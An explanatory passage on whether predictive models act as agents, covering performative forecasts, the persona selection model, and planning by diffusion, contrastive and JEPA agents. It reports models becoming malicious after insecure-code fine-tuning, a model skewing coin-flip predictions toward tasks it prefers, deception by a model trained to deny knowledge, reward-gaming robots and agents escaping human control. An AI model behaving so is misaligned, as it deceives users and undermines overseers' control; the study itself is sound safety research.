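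If the model now chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The records justify this inference when the expert makes the choice, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model's own choice reveals nothing. In the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}$ marks an action taken from outside the system,

$$p(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opened 1}) = 1, \qquad p(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{do}(\text{open 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

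This wouldn't matter in a story. If a model writes that Ann opened box 1, it can then write that she found the prize, and the text is still a good sample from the data. The error arises only when the text has to match what is in a real box.

The error can also prevent a model from learning from experience. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That result should lower its probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But the expert would have been six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best, so a model that treats its own choice as the expert's raises the probability to 33%. In two of three sample runs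 of 20 rounds, the imitator settled on a wrong machine. When the team treated the imitator's choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

One hypothetical example is a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the restaurant serves tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again. The model may be treating its own earlier statement as evidence. This could also explain why a model that invents a date may go on to write several sentences supporting it, since people in the training data who state a date confidently usually have some reason to.

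Masked diffusion has the same problem. Once the sampler has fixed a token, the network receives it in the same form as a token from the user. A model that can revise its earlier tokens may be able to correct a mistake, but its pretraining still doesn't teach it to distinguish its own guesses from text that reflects someone's knowledge.

Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts, an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices, so recordings alone aren't enough. The problem also becomes negligible when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts. A coding assistant that runs its program after every change will soon discover that the program doesn't work, even if the text around it sounds confident. So the problem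 limits how well a simulator can act in the real world, but it doesn't imply that the model has goals of its own.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the thing it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that names the fastest route, which then fills up with drivers who follow its advice. If a model selected its forecasts based on these effects, it would be acting on the world, which a pure simulator isn't supposed to do.

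Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 5%, customers stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average log loss is 0.199 nats for the 5% forecast and 0.056 for the 99% forecast, because the outcome is more predictable when failure is nearly certain. A system that picked the forecast with the lowest expected loss would therefore publish 99% and almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

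Pretraining does not reward this. The training text already exists, so the model's outputs can't change the right answer. The loss also scores each token given the real text around it, so a model can't gain by writing one token badly to make the next one easier. Alignment researchers call an objective myopic if it ignores later consequences in this way. The network does learn to compute things at one position that will be useful at later positions, since the later losses also adjust those earlier computations. But this changes only its internal computation, not the text it has to predict. Masked diffusion is also myopic, because it too trains on fixed text and scores each blank against the original word.

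Hubinger and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. Training neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its influence into account, because the model's predictions never influenced the training text, so what it does after release depends on how it generalises. Scoring each token separately also doesn't help in the case of the bank, because the forecast that has the influence is the one being scored.

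*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways a model could come to exploit its influence without being directly trained to do so. It might learn to search over possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models whose forecasts came true, regardless of why, and drop the others. Or a model trained only on historical data might infer, once in use, that its outputs now affect events.

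One remedy is to ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making this scenario believable by committing in advance to ignore the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain result, then asking the model to assume that result. But other AI systems might still guess what the forecast would have been and act on that. The researchers are more hopeful about asking only for predictions of worlds without powerful AI.

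### Do predictors come to act?

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same prediction error. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. A language model in pretraining can only revise its predictions. Some alignment writers argue that this will change, because models increasingly produce the text that their successors train on.

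A model could influence its successors' training data without wanting to. Suppose a model explains a formula unusually clearly. Students repeat the explanation in essays and blog posts, and developers include those pages in the next training run. If the next model makes the computation that produced the explanation, it will predict those pages better, so training will reinforce the computation. Over several generations of models, the remaining computations would include some that were reinforced because they changed what people write. The effect should grow if developers train models continuously or give them live access to the web, because the models' outputs would then return to them sooner.

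Parts of this loop clearly exist. Tice and colleagues showed that pretraining documents about AI can change how a model behaves, and Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on a model's own text will confirm its mistakes. But within any one training run, the text is fixed and the model gains nothing from influencing it. The pressure comes only from which text survives between runs, and the model's words are a small part of that text, so the pressure is probably weak at present, though nobody in this debate has measured it.

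### Simulated agents can still do damage

The most practical objection is that a model can be dangerous even if the goals belong only to the characters it simulates. If a model's text controls a bank account, a simulated embezzler can steal real money. WillPetillo (2025) argues in *Simulators vs Agents* that an AI may behave safely without being aligned, because it happens to simulate people who behave safely, and may become dangerous because it simulates someone who doesn't.

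It still matters whether the goals belong to a simulated character or are in the model's weights, because developers would look for the causes of harm in different places. A character lasts only as long as the text supports it, and a different prompt can replace it with one with the opposite aims. An agent whose goals are in the weights would keep them across prompts and might resist attempts to change them.

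The two possibilities may also be connected. To predict people who plan years ahead, a model needs machinery for long-term planning. Hubinger and colleagues point out that later training could repurpose this machinery to directly determine what the model does. A masked diffusion model trained on the same text would have to learn the same machinery.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied these ideas to finished assistants. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who talk to a chatbot are mostly talking to this character, so developers should predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response.

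The best evidence comes from training that generalises in strange ways. Models fine-tuned to insert security flaws into code without telling the user have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Models trained to use archaic names for birds have stated that the United States has 38 states. The training has no obvious technical connection to these results, but people who sabotage code are more likely than others to be malicious, and people who use those bird names are likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. The broader malice does not appear if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, in which case writing the same code is evidence of obedience.

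Marks and colleagues also draw on studies of activations. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls the malicious behaviour of models trained on such data, and that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction that corresponds to being an assistant. It is also present in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be somewhat skewed, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

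One objection is that the theory explains these results too easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained the models staying friendly. A partial answer is that the theory concerns the change caused by training, and flaws inserted for no apparent reason should make malice more likely, even if carelessness remains the most likely explanation. The bird names result is also hard to explain without the theory. But a theory that can identify the character only after the results are known isn't much use to a developer. For example, it would have been hard to guess that rewarding OLMo 3 for answers that software can check would select a character who agrees with users' opinions more often.

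Their own tests revealed a more direct difficulty for the view that the model is purely a predictor. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign the model a pleasant task for heads and a harmful one for tails, then had the model continue the user's message from where the result would appear. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each about 50%. Prediction alone gives no reason for this bias, because coins don't favour the Assistant and the model was continuing the user's words.

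Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences and use the Assistant as a mask. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into every character the network simulates. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to simulate a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case no character would be lying, but the system would still mislead the user, and a lie detector that looks for a dishonest character could miss the deception.

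### How much does reinforcement learning replace?

Developers often combine reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a text under the pretrained model, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Hubinger and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that this amounts to a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. In the example of Ann's flight, if the reward is the logarithm of her chance of catching the flight, $\beta = 1$ gives the calibrated predictor that takes the train 31% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$ the near-maximiser that takes it 99% of the time. On this description, a conditioned simulator and an agent differ only in degree.

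The formula describes what an ideally trained model would output, not how it would compute those outputs. Training might produce a network that simulates a very helpful person, or it might discard most of the simulation and keep only the part that works out how to get the reward. The two resulting networks could give the same answers in training but respond differently to unfamiliar requests. Hubinger and colleagues call the first, less worrying possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis (after reinforcement learning from human feedback) and consider it plausible but uncertain.

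The losses also favor different behavior. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so the model has to cover the whole range of human writing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalizes outputs people dislike, so a model can settle on one approved style and never use the others. This helps explain why models often become repetitive after this training. They become more repetitive than the formula implies, which suggests that real training does more than update on evidence.

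How far this goes depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. One study found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that later training mostly brings out existing abilities. Another found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning will give more opportunity for agency unrelated to any character to develop, especially on tasks that no human-like character could do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Their impression, based on experience rather than measurement, was that the persona model had not become a worse guide during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially.

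Others expect the Assistant to keep its name while training gradually changes what it is. An assistant rewarded for finishing tasks might still describe itself as honest but broaden its idea of honesty to include whatever helps it finish them. At some point, the character would no longer resemble anyone in the pretraining data, so distinguishing it from the network would stop being useful.

### Next-token prediction or human writing?

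Most evidence for the simulator thesis comes from models trained to predict the next token of human-written text, so it is easy to confuse the effects of the objective with those of the data. Chess can help separate the two. A model that perfectly learned to predict the moves of an engine that plays to win would play like the engine. Its training objective would be the same as that of a network trained to imitate grandmasters, but it would behave much more like a maximiser. A model trained on weather records would simulate storms and contain no characters.

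| Part of the thesis | Does it need next-token prediction? | Does it need human writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples match the data | No, masked diffusion has the same optimum | No |
| The text unfolds from beginning to end | Yes, or a sampler that works in that order | No |
| Training gives no reward for influencing the world | No, fixed data and separate scoring are enough | No |
| The model can simulate people with many different goals | No | Yes, or text that describes people equally well |
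| Post-training selects a human-like Assistant | Probably not | Yes |

The last row is the least certain, because the evidence for the persona selection model comes from autoregressive models. Researchers could fine-tune the base versions of LLaDA and Llama 3 on the same insecure code and check whether both become malicious in unrelated conversations. As with other tendencies, a shared result would be more informative than a difference, since a difference might only mean that LLaDA had learned less about the kind of person who sabotages code.

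Pretraining text also increasingly includes transcripts of AI agents. A model trained on them can learn to simulate systems that reinforcement learning has already shaped, and so pick up some of their goal-directed habits before its own post-training begins. Developers could filter out such text, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that the filter would have to be very thorough. If even a little AI writing gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data.

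## Planning and acting with each objective

Developers can turn a model that only predicts into an agent by letting its outputs determine what happens next. The training objective may then affect how well the agent plans. Autoregressive models write the first step of a plan before the last, which could be a problem when the right first step depends on how the plan has to end.

### A puzzle about looking ahead

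Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with a puzzle like a railway map. Several lines run out from a central station and never meet. The model gets a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stations and a destination at the end of one line, and has to write the route from the centre. Only the first stop is difficult, because every later station has just one neighbour further out. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because the line from the destination to the centre has no branches.

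They trained several autoregressive models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until the models fitted the training answers perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size, the models did no better than picking a line at random, so they were right about 20% of the time with five lines.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame training the model to predict each station from the true route up to that point. From the second stop onwards, the model can simply look up the previous station in the list and copy its neighbour. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, only predicting the first stop still requires tracing the route back from the destination.

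The right solution still has the lowest loss. With five lines, guessing the first stop gives an average loss of $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, while a perfect learner would have a loss of zero. But the model has to discover a chain of lookups all at once. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and a chain with one wrong step would do no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

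Models that learned to write the route in reverse did much better, which supports this explanation. Replacing the true route in the input with uninformative tokens also worked on some of the easier puzzles.

They conjectured that the same failure would affect harder tasks such as writing stories. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this because small changes to the task let autoregressive models learn it with standard methods. One such change was to hide or replace some of the route tokens in the input during training. These changes worked less well on larger maps. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also kept the standard training but added hints to the data about later parts of the route. The model could then generate its own subgoals and complete longer routes.

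More data also helps. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave autoregressive models up to 50 million different puzzles, and most versions of the task became learnable. As in ordinary pretraining, the models had to predict the map as well as the route. Models trained on next-token prediction can therefore learn to look ahead, but they may need a very large number of examples.

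### Working back from the destination

Masked training often hides the previous station, which makes the cheat less useful. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reported that models trained with a masked objective solved the puzzle reliably. When Trainin and colleagues trained diffusion and autoregressive versions of one transformer, the diffusion version needed far fewer puzzles, and its advantage grew with the size of the map.

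Trainin and colleagues then recorded the order in which the diffusion model filled the blanks. It started at the destination and worked back, so each step took a single lookup. The two models needed similar numbers of examples when both had to write the route backwards, and also when both had to predict only the first stop, which left the diffusion model no other blanks to fill on the way. The diffusion model's advantage came from the freedom to choose an order. The researchers conclude that it had found an efficient shortcut and had not learned to look ahead.

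The shortcut depends on the sampler. On routes of 20 stations, the model got 99.96% of stations right when it filled one blank per step, 99.6% with two, 76% with four and 36% with eight. When the team made it write a ten-station route in two blocks, it filled the first block forwards, because the end of the route was not yet available. Diffusion models generally write long texts in blocks, so they would often lose the shortcut.

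An autoregressive model can get the same benefit by reasoning before it answers, tracing the route back from the destination and then writing it out forwards. The puzzle is therefore good evidence about what next-token prediction learns easily, but weak evidence about how well a modern assistant can plan.

### Diffusion models as agents

An agent also has to act, read the result and decide what to do next. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, tested four diffusion models on simulated household chores, science experiments and navigation, and on requests that required calls to software tools:

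| Model | Type | Household chores | All simulated tasks | Tool use | Tool use over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Autoregressive | 76.1% | 45.0% | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Autoregressive | 45.5% | 31.8% | 39.5% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 5.2% | 7.5% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Dream | Diffusion | 0.7% | 3.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | Diffusion | 3.3% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 0% |
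| dLLM-Var | Diffusion | 0.7% | 2.0% | 28.0% | 0% |

The diffusion models often got stuck in retry loops, repeating the same failed action at least three times in a row. Most of them also wrote more malformed tool calls than the autoregressive models. Software that checked and repaired the format made only 14% of the outputs correct.

Lu and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' poor performance as agents to parallel generation, which they think weakens the dependence of each step on earlier ones. The sampler does matter, since a different one raised Fast-dLLM's score on household chores from 3.3% to 10.4%. But the models also differed in post-training. Dream, for example, came from Qwen2.5, and the comparison was with the newer Qwen3. The table therefore can't establish that the diffusion objective caused the poor performance.

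In February 2026 Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM AGENT*, reported a better-controlled comparison. They put a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 7 billion parameters, into the same web-research framework and fine-tuned both on the same examples of agents at work. These are the results on 110 difficult questions in Chinese:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
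| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Questions on which the agent wrote an overall plan | 38% | 62% |
| Questions with a malformed tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 59% | 66% |

The difference in planning is probably too large to be due to the choice of questions. It is also closer to a disposition than most results in this area, because the agents were equally accurate but tended to work differently. But the comparison used only one model of each kind, and the diffusion model's fine-tuning included a next-token loss as well as the diffusion loss.

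Zhen and colleagues also argue that each type of model suits different problems. The autoregressive agent did better on questions that required finding a chain of facts in order (20% against 10%). The diffusion agent did better on questions with several simultaneous conditions (24% against 12%) and on those with conflicting evidence (26.7% against 13.3%). These percentages are consistent with groups of 40, 25 and 15 questions, so the differences would amount to four, three and two questions, which is far too few to establish a pattern.

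### Writing plans and repairing them

Training on the task removes much of the gap that Lu and colleagues found. In *PLAN-AND-PATCH*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained DreamReasoner, a diffusion model, and the autoregressive Qwen3 to write complete plans, which a separate copy of Qwen3 then carried out. On household chores from the same benchmark, the diffusion model's plans succeeded 44.0% of the time and the autoregressive model's 45.5%. On a crafting game, the figures were 63% and 66%. All of the plans had a valid format, so diffusion models don't inevitably produce malformed output. The diffusion model also wrote its plans in 39% to 46% less time. But an autoregressive model took the actions, so these results don't show that a diffusion model can run the whole task.

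The team also tested both models on repairing plans, where the model replaces a faulty section and leaves the rest alone:

| Task | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| Writing travel and meeting plans, no training on the task | 33.0% | 48.6% |
| Repairing travel and meeting plans, no training on the task | 53.7% | 27.0% |
| Repairing household plans, after training | 28.4% | 27.7% |
| Repairing crafting plans, after training | 15.5% | 18.3% |

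Repair resembles the gap-filling that a masked diffusion model does throughout its training. The diffusion model's advantage disappeared on the tasks where both models had trained on repairs. This suggests that its objective gave it an early advantage that further training can also provide. However, these tasks differ from the ones where it had the advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on repairs.

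Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *DIFFUPLAN*, found a benefit that survived training. Their search agents begin with a plan and revise it as they find evidence. In one version, the agent adds a new plan and leaves the old one in its context. In the other, the agent edits the original plan in place. The team trained both versions of LLaDA2.0-mini and of Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it came from, on the same data. Scores measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one:

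| Model | New plan added | Plan edited in place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-mini (diffusion) | 47.80 | 50.24 | 2.44 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (autoregressive) | 49.54 | 50.01 | 0.47 |

Editing plans gained the diffusion model 7.12 points on questions where the version that added new plans had issued a request to replan, but only 0.20 points where it had not. That fits the idea that editing helps. The difference could also arise because an agent issues these requests when its search is going badly, so those questions leave more room for improvement. With editing, the diffusion and autoregressive agents were almost equal overall.

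Editing a plan in place makes oversight harder. Someone checking why an agent took an action would want to see the plan it had at the time, but later edits overwrite that plan, so developers would need to save every version.

The most favourable result for diffusion comes from chemistry. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, report that their diffusion agent did about 20% better overall than autoregressive agents under matched conditions. Chemical notation has dependencies in both directions, so the task may suit diffusion unusually well.

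They also offer a theoretical reason for the advantage. Suppose an agent has to make a costly decision $Z$, such as which tool to use, and a less costly one $R$, such as a setting. If errors in them have weights $w_Z$ and $w_R$, then deciding $R$ first lowers the weighted log loss by

$$(w_Z - w_R)\, I(Z; R \mid C)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the decisions and $C$ is the context. But the formula describes where the uncertainty falls, not how often the agent picks the wrong tool. For a perfect learner that samples one decision at a time, that rate would be the same in either order.

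These agent studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The worst results come from general-purpose diffusion models that had to take long sequences of actions or follow strict formats without being trained to do so. The better results come mostly from newer models trained on the task, and the benefits are clearest when an agent has to fit new text into an existing plan. Training on agent tasks seems to matter more than the objective for whether an agent works at all, though the objective does affect which skills come easily.

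### Contrastive scores as estimates of success

Contrastive scores can train an agent directly. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, pair a situation and an action with a situation from later in the same recording. Mismatched pairs use a later situation from elsewhere. If $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action and $g$ a possible future situation, the ideal score is

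$$f^*(s, a, g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g)}$$

Here $p(g \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the agent is in $g$ at a later time, with nearer times weighted more. The denominator is the same for every action, so the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to $g$.

Suppose a warehouse robot is at its charging dock in 10% of recorded moments. It is there in 30% of later moments after it turns left at a certain junction, and in 6% after it turns right. The scores are $\log 3 = 1.10$ for left and $\log 0.6 = -0.51$ for right, so a robot told to reach the dock turns left.

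The free term in InfoNCE could send the robot the wrong way, for example by adding 2 to the score for turning right. The main version of the 2022 method avoids this problem by classifying each pair separately as true or mismatched.

A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that score highly for whatever goal it receives. The agent then takes these actions and learns from the new recordings they produce, without anyone having to supply rewards or demonstrations.

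Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) scaled this up in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, using up to 1,024 layers where earlier work in the field typically used two to five. Performance on simulated movement tasks rose between twofold and fiftyfold, and new kinds of behaviour appeared. A simulated humanoid threw itself towards its target with four layers but walked upright with 16. In a maze, a 256-layer version learned to vault over the wall. Vaulting is a good way to reach the target, but a designer who wanted the humanoid to follow the corridors would have had to include that in the goal.

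### Joint-embedding prediction

Yann LeCun proposed another kind of agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while chief AI scientist at Meta. It relies on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the embedding of what comes next instead of its pixels or words. If $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $x$ the present scene, $a$ an action and $y$ the scene that follows, training reduces the distance

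$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert$$

The network can predict that a car will turn without predicting every leaf on a tree. But an encoder that gives every scene the same embedding would make the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings zero, so developers need an additional method to keep the embeddings of different scenes distinct.

The trained model predicts what an action would lead to, but it doesn't determine which result the agent prefers. In LeCun's design, a separate cost module does that. The agent considers possible sequences of actions, predicts the embeddings $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that would follow from each, and chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost $\sum_t C(s_t)$. Part of the cost is built in, and learning can't change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.

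LeCun argues that this would make AI safer than today's chatbots, because the system could act only to achieve the objectives people give it, subject to built-in guardrails. He has suggested guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler ones such as not running people over. The design does have an advantage. The agent checks each plan against its costs before acting, and a clever prompt can't change a fixed cost the way it can get around a chatbot's safety training.

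Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that the proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem. Nobody knows how to write "empathy" or "submission to humans" as a function that a computer can evaluate. LeCun's paper gives only brief ideas for the built-in costs, and Byrnes argues that an agent built on them would be callous towards people and try to escape human control. The architecture therefore determines where the costs go in the system but leaves open how to specify them, which is the alignment problem.

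Suppose a robot has to make a table match a photo of a clear one, and it loses 0.1 points per minute. Putting the plates away takes 12 minutes and loses 1.2 points. Sweeping them onto the floor takes one minute and loses 0.1. If the designers add a penalty of 5 points for breaking plates, the robot can put them in the bin in two minutes and lose 0.2. Each new rule blocks only the bad plans that the designers thought of, and a better planner will find more of the ones they missed.

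Even if the built-in part were perfect, the critic could also learn to mispredict what leads to high costs. Search tends to favour plans whose costs the model underestimates, because those plans look best.

After that exchange, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories could then pick up and place objects by planning towards a photo of the desired result. LeCun later left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-wrote, simplified the training to two loss terms. These systems plan mainly by minimizing the distance to a goal image, so they show that planning with JEPA works but don't test LeCun's safety claim. Byrnes still regards the problem as open, and in December 2025 he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions.

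### Where the goal comes from

In the contrastive and JEPA agents, the goal comes from the rule that selects actions and from whoever sets that rule's target, not from the self-supervised loss. With the same weights, the warehouse robot would go to the dock or, given a different command, to the loading bay. If the software picked the action with the lowest score instead of the highest, those weights would help the robot avoid the dock. Likewise, changing a JEPA agent's cost module would change what the agent does without changing what it predicts.

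Prediction and action are harder to separate in the language agents because one network does both. Even so, Zhou and colleagues rewarded both their diffusion and autoregressive agents for correct answers, and both learned to search for them. The pretraining objectives affected how well the agents used an editable plan, but there was no sign that they gave the agents different aims.

There are two important exceptions. First, a model trained with a predictive loss can learn a goal that is already in the data, as when it learns to imitate a chess engine that plays to win. Second, once a network has been trained with rewards for its actions, the goal may no longer be in a separate part that developers can replace. An actor trained only to reach the dock might keep heading there whatever command it received.

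The self-supervised loss also limits which goals an agent can pursue. If a JEPA encoder has learned to discard hairline cracks, it will give an intact cup and a cracked one the same embedding, and a planner that scores outcomes using only these embeddings can't make the robot handle the cracked cup more carefully.
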